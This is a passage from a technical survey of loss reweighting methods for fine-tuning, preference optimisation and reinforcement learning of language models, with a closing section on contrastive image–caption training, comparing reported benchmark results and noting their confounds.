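According to Li and colleagues, when a strong model gives a token a low probability, the token is often noise or just one of several acceptable wordings. A weak model's probabilities are uninformative, so it has to learn from every token. To test the claim about strong models, they dropped every token with a probability below 0.2 and trained on the rest with the log loss. In mathematics this worked about as well as DFT, reaching 38.2 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

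Another of their experiments is harder to explain by the model learning better mathematics. They trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model only on the 10% of tokens it already predicted most confidently, and it did far better than with ordinary fine-tuning on all tokens. A model can hardly learn new mathematics from tokens it already predicts almost perfectly, but it can become more confident about them, which matters when the test samples its answers.

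DFT's advantage also seems to grow with model size. In mathematics, it widened steadily as Li and colleagues went from a 3-billion to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. In general instruction tuning, an automatic judge preferred the DFT model's answers 41.0% of the time at 3 billion parameters, 49.6% at 7 billion and 57.5% at 14 billion. Li and colleagues present this as a comparison in which only base model size changes, but their appendix lists a different batch size for each model and learning rates that fall from 0.00005 to 0.000001. These differences could explain some of the trend.

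### Noise as well as strength

Label quality also affects which objective works better, so the strength of the base model can't be the whole explanation. Li and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Both models could already answer more than 80% of the questions correctly. With the original labels, ERM beat DFT by 95.0% to 93.4% at 14 billion parameters and by 91.0% to 86.2% at 7 billion. After they altered some of the labels, ERM fell to about 27% on both models, while DFT reached 91.6% at 14 billion and 85.0% at 7 billion.

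The collapse is oddly large. The paper describes the noise as small, and a few random errors shouldn't stop a model from learning the majority answer, yet 27% is close to guessing among four options. The ERM runs may have failed partly for some other reason.

The theory in the paper also depends on noise. It asks which objective reduces the error rate faster at the very start of training, in a simplified model:

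1. If the training token is the right one, pulling harder always helps. The log loss has an extra factor of 1/p, so it improves the model faster than DFT, however strong the model is.
2. If the training token is wrong and the model already gives it and the right token a substantial share of the probability, pulling harder does damage, and DFT does less of it.
3. DFT therefore comes out ahead for a strong model only if enough of the training tokens are wrong. For a model that spreads its probability evenly over the vocabulary, the log loss wins at almost any rate of error.

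In worked solutions, "wrong" probably has to include tokens that are only one of several valid choices. For example, a solution can begin with "Let" or "Suppose", and training a model to reproduce whichever word the author chose teaches it nothing about mathematics.

### Sharper output

If both openings are acceptable, the two objectives lead to different models. Suppose 60% of the solutions begin with "Let" and 40% with "Suppose". The log loss is lowest when the model reproduces these proportions. DFT maximises the average probability of the token in the data. That average is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 for a model that matches the proportions and 0.6 for one that always writes "Let", so a DFT model trained for long enough would stop writing "Suppose".

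*Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning* (Hu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how this sharpening happens. If each update fully minimises the loss under the current weights, a token's new probability is proportional to its old probability times its frequency in the data. After k such updates, its probability is proportional to its starting probability times its frequency raised to the power k. A model that started with equal probabilities would write "Let" 60% of the time after one update and 98% after ten. Real updates are far smaller, so the sharpening takes many more steps, but it goes in the same direction.

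Sharper output helps in a test that samples answers, because one unlucky token can ruin a long solution. If each token in a 500-token solution has a 0.5% chance of ruining it, only 8% of solutions avoid such an error. At 0.1%, 61% do. Wu and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1, meaning that the model picks each token with the probability it predicted. (This temperature is unrelated to the one in exponential weights.) A lower temperature favours the most likely tokens, which gives any model some of the same protection without fine-tuning.

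Hu and colleagues used such a setting, sampling at 0.7 and leaving out the least likely tokens. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DFT then beat ERM by only 2.1 points (35.9 against 33.9), compared with 13.5 points in the original study. Their training set was a tenth of the size and their learning rate a fifth, so the sampling may not explain the whole difference. But before fine-tuning, the model scored 33.7 in their test and 21.3 in Wu and colleagues' test, which suggests that the testing procedure matters a great deal.

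Sharpening can hurt performance when a model gets several attempts. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 61.1% of problems at least once in eight tries before fine-tuning, 57.5% after ERM and 49.8% after DFT. DFT also scored below ERM on this measure for two smaller models, but above it for Qwen3-8B.

### Weights from the starting model

In DFT, a token that starts with a high probability gets a large weight, which raises its probability and therefore its weight. Wang, Salzmann and colleagues (2026) tracked this effect in *PriFT*, using a model they fine-tuned on medical questions. They sorted the tokens of 64 other answers into five groups by initial probability. During training, the typical probability rose almost to one in the groups that started highest and fell towards zero in those that started lowest.

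Their remedy, also called PriFT, takes the probabilities from a frozen copy of the model as it was before fine-tuning. In their tests, any other frozen copy did worse, and one that had already trained on 2,000 examples did substantially worse. With fixed token weights, the model's probability for each token settles in proportion to the token's frequency in the data times its starting probability. If the starting model gave "Let" and "Suppose" equal probabilities, the proportions in the example stay at 60 to 40.

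An earlier method, anchored supervised fine-tuning (ASFT), keeps DFT's weights but adds a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model. The table shows Wang and colleagues' results for these methods on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with 100,000 training examples and 16 attempts per problem. It includes EAFT, Diao and colleagues' entropy-based method.

| Method | Token weight | Use of the starting model | Average accuracy | Solved at least once |
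|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | – | – | 21.0 | 64.1 |
| ERM | 1 | None | 23.5 | 55.5 |
| DFT | Current probability | None | 35.9 | 53.9 |
| EAFT | Current entropy | None | 23.1 | 56.8 |
| ASFT | Current probability | At every step | 35.9 | 60.9 |
| PriFT | Starting probability | One pass before training | 39.7 | 68.6 |

Anchoring left DFT's average unchanged and restored seven points of the lost variety, while PriFT improved both measures. The ranking was similar on code. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, already instruction-tuned, averaged 51.8 on four programming tests before further training, 43.9 after ERM, 42.2 after DFT, 47.6 after ASFT and 55.3 after PriFT. DFT thus did worse than ERM in a domain where the model was strong, which doesn't fit a rule based on strength alone.

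PriFT and ASFT both need extra compute. PriFT runs one scoring pass before training, which takes as much compute as FLOW's, and then stores one number per token. ASFT's penalty compares whole distributions, and storing those would take a number for every vocabulary entry at every position. In practice, the starting model therefore runs alongside the model being trained, which adds about a third to the arithmetic of every step.

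Hu and colleagues' own method, SPFT, also needs a frozen copy of the starting model. It shows this copy the final answer to the problem before asking for the probability of each token in the solution. By Bayes' rule, the resulting weight is

starting probability × (chance of the answer after the token / chance of the answer before it).

SPFT doubles the weight of a solution step if that step raises the starting model's chance of reaching the right answer from 20% to 40%. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, SPFT raised the average score to 42.7, compared with 38.7 for PriFT in the same tests, but on Qwen3-8B the basic version of SPFT scored slightly lower than PriFT. The method works only when the training data include a checkable answer or something similar.

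### Errors and new information

All these methods require an assumption about what a token's low probability means. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two cases. The model may be unsure, in which case the token is useful to learn from, or it may confidently prefer a sensible alternative, in which case the token is probably noise. DFT gives both tokens the same small weight if their probabilities are equal.

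The correct token can have a low probability because the model strongly favors another token or because it is uncertain, and entropy distinguishes these cases. Suppose the correct token has a probability of 0.01. If the model gives the other 99% to a single token, the entropy of its prediction is 0.06 nats. If it spreads its probability evenly over a hundred tokens, the entropy is 4.6 nats. EAFT weights each token by the entropy of the model's leading candidates, so the correct token gets almost no weight in the first case and much more in the second. Computing the weights takes a little arithmetic on the output probabilities but no second model, much like the entropy weights that Su and colleagues used in pretraining.

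But a confident model can also be wrong. If it assigns high probability to an outdated fact, EAFT cannot distinguish the correction from an error in the data and suppresses it. *Probability-Entropy Calibration* (Yu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) introduces RankTuner, which instead gives the most weight to tokens where the model was confident and wrong. It compares the correct token's rank among the model's candidates with the rank expected from how spread out the prediction is. A token that ranks much lower than expected gets a weight of up to 2, and one that ranks much higher gets as little as 0.5. Where the model was unsure, the weight stays close to 1.

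Yu and colleagues also inserted noise into training texts and checked which tokens received the largest weights. The top tenth of tokens by weight contained 55% of the noise when the weights depended on entropy, 40% when they depended on probability and 26% with RankTuner, compared with 10% expected by chance. The probability-based weights presumably favoured unlikely tokens, since DFT would have given random insertions some of the lowest weights. If so, the 40% figure is direct evidence that robust weights on single tokens can emphasise noise.

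*Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* points out that a weight that can't be negative can weaken or strengthen the pull towards a token but never reverse it, so such weights can't make a model unlearn something. Its method first fine-tunes the model as usual, then trains small gates that can weaken, strengthen or reverse the learned changes at each position. It beat DFT by 1.9 to 6.1 points in mathematics on three models. But it trains the gates to make predictions more certain, so sharper output may again account for part of the gain. The second round of training also takes extra compute.

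### What this means for robust weights

Robust weights applied to tokens would do the reverse of DFT. The results in mathematics therefore suggest that they would do harm when the base model is strong and the answers contain arbitrary or faulty tokens, as is the case in much of the fine-tuning of large models. RGD's ceiling would limit the damage, since the unlikely token's pull would rise only from 9.9 to 15 times that of the likely one.

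The results at the weak end don't show that robust token weights would help there, and ERM may already push hard enough on unlikely tokens. Li, Qiu and colleagues found that the best value of α on the puzzles was 0.1, the smallest they tried in that comparison, but robust weights correspond to a negative α, which they didn't test. They show mathematically that focal loss pushes harder on unlikely tokens than log loss does, but didn't train a model with it.

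The conclusion also does not carry over to weights on whole texts. For example, in one text of 100 tokens, the model might give 95 tokens a probability of 0.99 and the other five, perhaps typing errors, a probability of 0.01. In another text of the same length, it might give every token a probability of 0.5.

| | Mostly easy, five very hard tokens | Moderately hard throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.24 | 0.69 |
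| Total pull, ERM | 5.9 | 50 |
| Total pull, DFT | 1.0 | 25 |

Robust weighting of whole texts gives more weight to the second text, which has the higher average loss. DFT also increases its relative influence, from 8 times that of the first text under ERM to 25 times, by the rough measure of total pull. Down-weighting hard tokens can therefore shift the emphasis towards a hard text.

Wu and colleagues tested weighting whole answers. Weighting each answer by its full probability barely changed the model, because the product of hundreds of token probabilities is close to zero. If each token had probability 0.9, a 500-token answer would have a weight of about 10⁻²³. They then used the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which equals exp(−average loss) and so gives easy answers more weight. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B this scored 17.2, slightly below the 18.0 of ERM, while the token weights,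 which favour easy tokens, scored 31.6.

A training run could therefore give more weight to hard texts and, within each text, less weight to the least likely tokens. The balanced fine-tuning study on biomedical questions tested such a combination, and its result depended heavily on the token weights.

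## Preference training and reinforcement learning

After supervised fine-tuning, developers usually train a language model further on judgements of its answers. Loss-based weights add little compute at this stage too, but a high loss is a worse guide to what the model should learn. In preference data, a high loss often indicates a wrong label, and one of the main "robust" methods favours examples with low losses. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training answers, which takes so long that the time needed to compute the weights hardly matters.

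### Dr. DPO

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one of which a person or another model preferred. It compares the model being trained, π, with a frozen copy of the starting model, π₀. The margin of a pair is

m = β × [log(π(preferred)/π₀(preferred)) − log(π(rejected)/π₀(rejected))],

where β is a constant, often 0.1. The model's implied probability that the label is right is ν = 1/(1 + exp(−m)), and the loss is −log ν. The gradient of this loss with respect to the margin has size 1 − ν, so even with equal weights, pairs that the model ranks wrongly pull harder than pairs it ranks correctly.

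Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, add a reweighting step and call the result Dr. DPO, short for "distributionally robustifying DPO". (This is a different group from the Wu and colleagues who introduced DFT.) Dr. DPO finds the distribution of pairs, within a Kullback–Leibler radius of the data, that maximises the average of log ν. Because log ν is the negative of the loss, this is the nearby distribution with the smallest average loss, whereas DRO uses the one with the largest. This is the min–min problem that Kumar and Amid used against wrong labels, although the paper describes it as a worst case.

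With a fixed temperature T (β′ in the paper), the KL-DRO derivation gives the objective −T log E[ν^(1/T)], where E is the average over pairs. Replacing the mean loss with this expression takes one line of code.

Differentiating it as with the KL-DRO dual gives each pair the weight ν^(1/T)/E[ν^(1/T)], which is larger when the model already agrees with the label. The table shows each pair's effect on the margin, which is this weight times 1 − ν. It omits the normaliser because that is the same for every pair.

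| Method | Pull at ν = 0.9 | Pull at ν = 0.5 | Pull at ν = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Dr. DPO, T = 1 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| KL-DRO, γ = 1 | 0.11 | 1.00 | 9.00 |

At the default T = 1, Dr. DPO in effect maximises the average probability of the preference labels, much as DFT does with tokens. Wu and colleagues illustrate the weighting with a correctly labelled pair with a loss of 0.1 and a mislabelled pair with a loss of 1. The correct pair gets only 71% of the weight at the default, but more than 99.9% at T = 0.1.

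When training begins, the model is identical to the frozen copy, so every margin is zero and all the weights are equal. The weights can reflect label quality only after the model has learned something from the majority of labels, so the method depends on most labels being right.

### Flipped labels

Wu and colleagues tested the method with Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic HH, a collection of about 170,000 dialogues with an assistant. They swapped the preferred and rejected answers in a random share of the training pairs. The table shows the percentage of test pairs the model ranked correctly. rDPO is a variant of DPO that corrects for an estimated rate of wrong labels.

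| Labels flipped | DPO | rDPO | Dr. DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.6 | 64.4 | 66.2 |
| 10% | 62.3 | 62.7 | 65.4 |
| 20% | 61.3 | 62.5 | 64.2 |
| 30% | 58.5 | 60.6 | 62.7 |
| 40% | 55.2 | 57.1 | 58.8 |

Dr. DPO scored 2.6 points higher than DPO with the original labels and 3.6 points higher with 40% of them flipped. Wu and colleagues think the first gain suggests that some of the original labels were already wrong. The best temperature fell as they added noise, as one would expect if the weights help by suppressing bad pairs.

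The results for generated text are harder to interpret. GPT-4 chose the Dr. DPO model's answer over the dataset's preferred answer 56.7% of the time with the original labels and 61.7% with 40% of them flipped. Flipping labels shouldn't improve a model, so this measure probably reflects something besides how well the model learned the preferences. On Llama2-13B, the largest model in the study, the rate was 63.7% for Dr. DPO and 59.1% for DPO.

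A later method, PC-Dr.DPO, applies similar weights to labels that the model produces itself. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a model generates 32 answers to each prompt, treats the most common final answer as correct, and trains on pairs in which one answer matches it and the other doesn't. PC-Dr.DPO normalises the weights within each prompt and makes the temperature proportional to the share of answers in the majority. If the vote is close, the weights become sharper and the update tends to be smaller.

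With models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, PC-Dr.DPO beat the best of three rival methods in 18 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark and tied it in six, though in two of the ties every method had collapsed. Replacing the adaptive temperature with a constant one lowered one model's accuracy from 45.8% to 42.0% on AMC, a set of competition problems, and from 73.3% to 72.3% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The ablations don't show how much the weighting itself contributed, because none of them used equal weights. The weights also can't help when the model confidently favours a wrong answer, because the vote then looks reliable.

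### Favouring pairs with high losses

Besides containing wrong labels, preference data may come from people whose priorities differ from those of the model's users. DRO is meant to handle this kind of population change. In this case, the hard pairs may come from an underrepresented group.

*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) presents two methods for such shifts. KLDPO applies KL-DRO to the DPO loss ℓ, which gives each pair a weight proportional to exp(ℓ/τ), or ν^(−1/τ), where τ is a temperature. This is Dr. DPO's weight with the sign of the exponent reversed, and it takes the same few operations per pair. WDPO uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability mass must move to turn one distribution into another, so its worst case can alter the examples as well as their proportions. The usual approximation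 penalises how quickly the loss changes with the input, which requires at least one more backward pass.

*Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey, points out that both methods are risky because they concentrate on pairs with high losses, and preference labels can be systematically wrong. In the pull table, a mislabelled pair at ν = 0.1 would have 100 times as much influence under KL-DRO as under Dr. DPO. None of Wu and colleagues' baselines favours high-loss pairs, so their experiments don't measure how much damage doing so causes.

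Kim, Verma and colleagues argue that these methods guard against too much, since the worst case may consist of prompts and answers that hardly ever occur. In *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), they leave the weight of each pair alone and make only its label less certain. Their method, DPO-PRO, needs an estimate q of the probability that the first answer is better. It replaces q with

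- q + √(ρq(1 − q)) if the model currently favours the second answer
- q − √(ρq(1 − q)) if the model currently favours the first

and keeps the result between 0 and 1. With q = 0.7 and ρ = 0.1, the new value is 0.84 or 0.56. This is a chi-squared worst case for each label, and it amounts to penalising confidence where the preference is unclear.

The formula takes a few operations, but obtaining q can take a lot of compute. In one experiment, Kim and colleagues asked a language model to judge each of 9,500 pairs ten times. With an ordinary yes-or-no label, q is 0 or 1, so the square root is zero and the method is plain DPO.

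They also tested DPO-PRO on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, with the 3.8-billion-parameter model Phi-3-mini. They mixed each preference with its opposite to simulate wrong labels. The table shows how often an automatic reward model gave the trained model's answer a higher score than the dataset's preferred answer.

| Method | No flips | 30% flipped | 60% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.8 | 28.2 | 21.8 |
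| Dr. DPO | 29.4 | 29.1 | 21.4 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 32.6 | 27.8 | 22.0 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 27.2 | 27.0 | 24.1 |

Kim and colleagues say that DPO-PRO beats the baselines at every noise level by this measure, but at 30% it did worse than both. Its advantage at 60% may not mean much, because most of the signal is then reversed. A true preference of 90% becomes 42%, so a model that learned less from the data would do better.

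Dr. DPO helped when 30% of the labels were wrong but did slightly worse than DPO at 60%, which is consistent with its needing most labels to be correct. The test may understate its benefit because each batch contained only two pairs. If the code normalised the weights within each batch, Dr. DPO could down-weight a wrongly labelled pair only when the other pair happened to have a lower loss.

A second experiment used Llama 3 8B to write scoring rules for a maternal health programme that must choose which women to phone. At 30% noise, DPO-PRO won 63.9% of comparisons, Dr. DPO 54.8% and DPO 45.0%. But without noise, DPO-PRO won only 35.3% and DPO 55.0%. Noise is unlikely to improve a method by nearly 29 points, so the evaluation is probably unreliable.

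Sahu and Wells (2026), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, replace DPO with REBEL, which turns preference training into regression. The model generates two answers, a reward model scores both, and the update minimizes the squared error between the change in their relative log-probability and the difference in their scores. The KL version of their method, DRO-REBEL, gives more weight to pairs with large errors. If it uses the standard KL-DRO weights, these are exponential in the squared error, so at a temperature of 1, a pair with an error of 2 would weigh about 20 times as much as one with an error of 1. The chi-squared version solves for one extra number per update, and the Wasserstein version adds a gradient penalty.

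Sahu and Wells report that DRO-REBEL outperformed earlier robust and ordinary methods when preferences shifted to new mixtures, including on two benchmarks from Xu, Vemuri and colleagues. For a simplified model with d parameters and n preference pairs, they also prove a bound on the squared parameter error that is proportional to d/n. With 8 billion parameters and 60,000 pairs, d/n is over 100,000, so the bound gives no useful guarantee for full fine-tuning of a large model.

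| Method | How it changes the data | Work beyond DPO | Shift tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. DPO | Weight ν^(1/T), normalised | A few operations per pair | Flipped labels |
| KLDPO | Weight exp(ℓ/τ), normalised | A few operations per pair | New mixtures of preferences |
| WDPO | Alters the examples | At least one backward pass | New mixtures of preferences |
| DPO-PRO | Moves the label probability towards the less favoured answer | A few operations, plus graded labels | Flipped preferences |
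| DRO-REBEL (KL) | More weight for large regression errors | New answers and reward scores | New mixtures of preferences |

### Reweighting prompts by difficulty

On problems with checkable answers, a model can learn from its own attempts. A step of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method, goes as follows:

1. The model generates several answers to each prompt.
2. A checker rewards each answer, for instance with 1 if it is correct and −1 if it isn't.
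3. The software subtracts the prompt's average reward and divides by the standard deviation, which gives each answer's advantage.
4. The update makes answers with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely.

If every answer to a prompt is wrong, all the advantages are zero and the prompt contributes nothing, whatever its weight. With four answers and a 5% chance of success on each, this happens 81% of the time. Giving the hardest prompts more weight therefore has little effect.

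*Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Panaganti, Liang and colleagues, 2026) applies group DRO to GRPO. Its method, Prompt-GDRO, sorts prompts into ten groups by how often their recent sets of eight answers included a correct one, so prompts move between groups as the model improves. It keeps a moving average S of each group's mean loss and multiplies the advantages of the group's answers by exp(0.65 × S), up to a limit of 15. A prompt's past results are useful because the prompt comes up repeatedly, unlike a text in one-pass pretraining.

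The loss in this formula is a doubtful measure of difficulty. GRPO's advantages add up to zero for each prompt, so the mean loss on newly generated answers is close to zero for both easy and hard prompts. But the paper's plots show clearly uneven weights, so the code may use a more informative signal than the formula. Late in training, the largest weights go to groups in which 60% to 90% of the recent sets of eight answers included a correct one. In practice, the method seems to favour problems that the model can often solve within eight attempts.

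Panaganti and colleagues trained three Qwen3 base models on 14,100 mathematics problems. The table shows accuracy averaged over six benchmarks, and the percentage of problems solved at least once in eight attempts. Rollout-GDRO, a companion method, varies the number of answers per prompt instead of the weights.

| Model | Measure | GRPO | Prompt-GDRO | Rollout-GDRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | Average accuracy | 25.8 | 29.7 | 30.0 |
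| | Solved at least once | 50.7 | 55.7 | 56.1 |
| 4B | Average accuracy | 38.0 | 43.6 | 43.5 |
| | Solved at least once | 56.3 | 63.7 | 62.3 |
| 8B | Average accuracy | 43.6 | 46.9 | 46.1 |
| | Solved at least once | 62.0 | 67.6 | 67.8 |

Prompt-GDRO outperformed GRPO in all 18 model-benchmark comparisons, which is among the most consistent evidence for reweighting in billion-parameter models. The paper's headline gains of 9% to 13% are relative. The share of problems solved at least once rose by 4.9 to 7.4 percentage points.

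The scores come from each run's best checkpoint, which inflates every method's results and makes small differences less reliable. The paper doesn't report variation across repeated runs. Rollout-GDRO also did about as well without reweighting any prompts, so reweighting may be just one way to direct more training effort to problems of intermediate difficulty.

### Reweighting parts of an answer

In *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (2026), Jin, Hu and Paschalidis apply DRO to spans of an answer. They start from reinforced token optimisation (RTO), which rewards each token based on how much more likely it is under a DPO-trained model than under the starting model. Their method, DRTO, cuts each answer into at most eight spans of at least 16 tokens. It cuts where the model generated a token with a probability below 5%, on the grounds that such tokens often begin a new step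 in the reasoning.

DRTO averages the loss within each span and compares all the spans in a batch of 256 answers. The KL version uses exponential weights with a radius of 0.01. The chi-squared version minimises the mean loss plus √0.1 times the standard deviation, which gives each span the weight

1 + 0.32 × (span's loss − mean loss) / standard deviation,

relative to its ordinary weight. A span one standard deviation above the mean gets about 32% more weight in this version and roughly 15% more in the KL version. The effective sample sizes are about 91% and 98% of the batch, so both versions are mild. A high loss here mostly means that the span did worse than expected, so the weights emphasise discouraging bad spans over reinforcing good ones.

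The researchers trained Llama3-8B on mathematics and Qwen3-8B on programming. The table shows accuracy in percent, with supervised fine-tuning on the same data for comparison.

| Test | Supervised fine-tuning | RTO | DRTO, chi-squared | DRTO, KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 61.4 | 73.2 | 78.7 | 77.3 |
| GSM8K in Spanish | 63.6 | 66.0 | 66.8 | 67.6 |
| MATH-500 | 17.4 | 18.0 | 22.4 | 18.8 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 24.8 | 26.3 | 27.3 | 26.3 |
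| HumanEval (programming) | 84.8 | 87.8 | 88.4 | 85.4 |
| MBPP (programming) | 69.4 | 60.6 | 69.0 | 70.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.5 | 37.8 | 40.0 | 40.5 |

The abstract reports gains of 4.4 points on MATH-500 and 2.7 on LiveCodeBench, but these come from different versions of the method. The chi-squared version gained 4.4 points on MATH-500, or 22 problems, while the KL version gained 0.8. On LiveCodeBench, the KL version scored 2.7 points above the RTO baseline, the same as supervised fine-tuning. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that this baseline is weak on code and that each result comes from a single seed.

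The baseline, RTO, also had different settings from DRTO in the mathematics runs. It generated 256 answers at a time, compared with 512 for DRTO, and its initial penalty for moving away from the starting model was twice as large. Either difference could account for part of the gain. When Jin and colleagues trained on GSM8K itself, RTO scored 80.2%, the KL version 80.1% and the chi-squared version 79.8%, so the weights didn't help when the training and test problems both came from GSM8K.

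Weighting whole answers instead of spans still kept most of the improvement over RTO on GSM8K, with the two versions scoring 77.7% and 76.8%, but both scored only 18.6% on MATH-500. Adding the span weights to proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the older reinforcement-learning method that RTO builds on, raised the GSM8K score from 73.2% to 77.4% and 77.0% but lowered the MATH-500 score from 17.0% to 14.2% and 15.8%. The benefit on harder problems therefore depends on which method the weights are added to.

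### The cost of generating answers

Generation is slow even though it takes only 2 operations per parameter for each token, compared with 6 for training. The model has to produce tokens one after another, and the hardware must read all the parameters for each one. An 8-billion-parameter model occupies 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so at 3 terabytes a second, a 2,000-token answer takes at least 11 seconds. Training on the finished answer takes about a quarter of a second at 400 trillion operations a second, because the network can process all its tokens at once. Answers generated together can share each read of the parameters, but the batch still takes as long as its longest answer.

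Jin and colleagues' run times are consistent with this. DPO, which learns from stored answers, took 2 hours 7 minutes, while PPO took almost 7 hours and RTO took 10 hours. The comparison is only indirect, because DPO used a different dataset and PPO also trains a second network to predict rewards.

The chi-squared and KL versions of DRTO took 16% and 17% longer than RTO, which is more than the "little to no additional runtime" described in the paper and far more than the arithmetic for the weights would require. The code computes the weights over the whole batch instead of over each microbatch, which can require an extra forward pass, but the different batch settings may also have affected the time.

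Panaganti and colleagues timed the stage of Prompt-GDRO that computes advantages. On the 4-billion-parameter model, it took 0.355 seconds per step, compared with 0.043 for GRPO. The extra 0.3 seconds would be about half a percent of a one-minute step. They also define difficulty from eight answers per prompt but train on only four. Generating the other four just to measure difficulty would take far longer than computing the advantages, but they say the number of answers stays the same.

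Low weights waste more compute when generation takes most of the training time. In supervised training, the software can skip the backward pass for an example with zero weight, which saves most of that example's compute. In reinforcement learning, it has usually generated the answers before it can calculate their weights. Deciding in advance how many answers to generate for each prompt avoids this waste.

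Rollout-GDRO generates 2 to 12 answers per prompt, depending on the prompt's difficulty group, while keeping the average at 4. Under the paper's simplified theory, the best number is proportional to the standard deviation of the gradient from one answer. Suppose the variance of that gradient is 1 for half the prompts and 9 for the other half. Generating four answers for every prompt gives an average variance of 1.25, while generating two for the first half and six for the second gives 1.0, a 20% reduction for the same number of answers. The total number of tokens could still rise, because harder problems often need longer answers, so a fair comparison would hold the number of generated tokens fixed.

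## Large vision and image–text models

Nobody seems to have fine-tuned a billion-parameter vision model with robust weights on individual images. The largest vision model tested with RGD had 120 million parameters. The largest image model fully fine-tuned with any robust weights appears to have 306 million, and those weights applied to groups of images. Many larger models do use a form of robust weighting in pretraining, because the standard loss for matching images with captions is a version of KL-DRO.

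### Robust weights on wrong captions

CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in 2021, trains an image encoder and a text encoder together. Each encoder turns its input into a list of numbers, and the cosine similarity sᵢⱼ measures how well image i matches caption j. The contrastive loss for image i is

−log [exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ)],

where τ is a temperature and the sum runs over all the captions in the batch. The loss is low when the image matches its own caption much better than it matches the others, which are called negatives. CLIP computes the same loss for each caption against all the images.

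Let ℓᵢⱼ = sᵢⱼ − sᵢᵢ, the amount by which a wrong caption's score exceeds the right one's. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) turns the loss into log Σⱼ exp(ℓᵢⱼ/τ). For a fixed τ, multiplying by τ and replacing the sum with an average changes the loss only by a scale factor and a constant. The result is τ log E[exp(ℓᵢⱼ/τ)], the KL-DRO dual with a sharpness of 1/τ. Each negative therefore gets a weight proportional to exp(sᵢⱼ/τ).

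The table shows these weights for four wrong captions. The temperature of 0.5 is common in contrastive learning on images alone, and CLIP training often starts at 0.07.

| Temperature | Similarity 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.28 | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20.0% | 24.4% | 27.0% | 28.6% | 3.9 |
| 0.07 | 3.7% | 15.6% | 31.8% | 48.9% | 2.7 |
| 0.01 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.7% | 95.2% | 1.1 |

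Wu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Contrastive Learning via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, prove the equivalence and show that the temperature acts as the Lagrange multiplier on the divergence. For a small radius, the temperature is roughly the standard deviation of the similarities divided by the square root of twice the radius. Halving the temperature therefore quadruples the radius if the standard deviation stays the same.

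In Wu and colleagues' tests of SimCLR, which learns by matching two distorted copies of the same image, lowering the temperature from 0.5 to 0.2 raised accuracy on the STL10 image dataset from 81.05% to 87.91%. They also point out that some of the largest weights go to negatives that are actually good matches, such as a second photograph of the same kind of animal. Other robust weights share this weakness. Their alternative, ADNCE, reshapes the weights so that the hardest negatives no longer dominate, and it needs no extra compute.

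The equivalence doesn't show that weighting training examples works at scale, because CLIP gives every image the same weight and applies robust weights only to the wrong captions for each image. The same algebra covers ordinary classification. *To Cool or not to Cool?* (2024) applies it to the softmax over a language model's vocabulary and gives each prediction its own temperature. In this sense, a language model trained with equal weights on every text already does KL-DRO over the incorrect tokens at each prediction.

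### DRRho-CLIP

*Model Steering* (Wei, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses a pretrained reference model to change the weights on the negatives. Its method, DRRho-CLIP, subtracts the reference model's ℓᵢⱼ from the ℓᵢⱼ of the model being trained before taking the exponential. A wrong caption gets a large weight only if the model being trained scores it higher, relative to the correct caption, than the reference model does.

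Suppose that one wrong caption describes the image almost perfectly and another doesn't. The new model's values of ℓᵢⱼ are −0.05 and −0.10, and the reference model's are −0.02 and −0.15. At a temperature of 0.01, the ordinary loss gives the first caption 148 times the weight of the second. After subtracting the reference model's values, the results are −0.03 and 0.05, and the second caption has about 3,000 times the weight of the first. DoReMi uses a reference model for the same reason.

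The theory extends the variance argument for DRO. DRRho's error bound depends on the variance of the difference between the trained model's loss and the reference model's loss, which should be smaller than the variance of the loss itself. Wei and colleagues measured it to be about 40% smaller. They also derive that DRRho needs only about √m examples to match a reference model trained on m. However, the bound's constants grow with the complexity of the model, and for networks of this size the bound is far larger than the greatest possible loss.

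DRRho-CLIP adds little work to each step. The reference model processes the dataset once before training, and the software then loads its stored outputs from disk. For 192 million pairs, at 512 two-byte numbers per image and per caption, these outputs take up about 400 gigabytes. Like TERM, the method keeps moving averages of the exponentials, but it keeps one for every image and every caption. The averages take up another 1.5 gigabytes and let the method use small batches.

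The model trained in the main experiments was a ViT-B/16, which has about 150 million parameters including its text encoder. The table shows its accuracy on ImageNet without training on ImageNet labels. FastCLIP is the baseline without a reference model. Distillation trains the new model to imitate the reference model's similarities.

| Training pairs | Reference model (its accuracy) | FastCLIP | DRRho-CLIP | FastCLIP with distillation | DRRho-CLIP with distillation |
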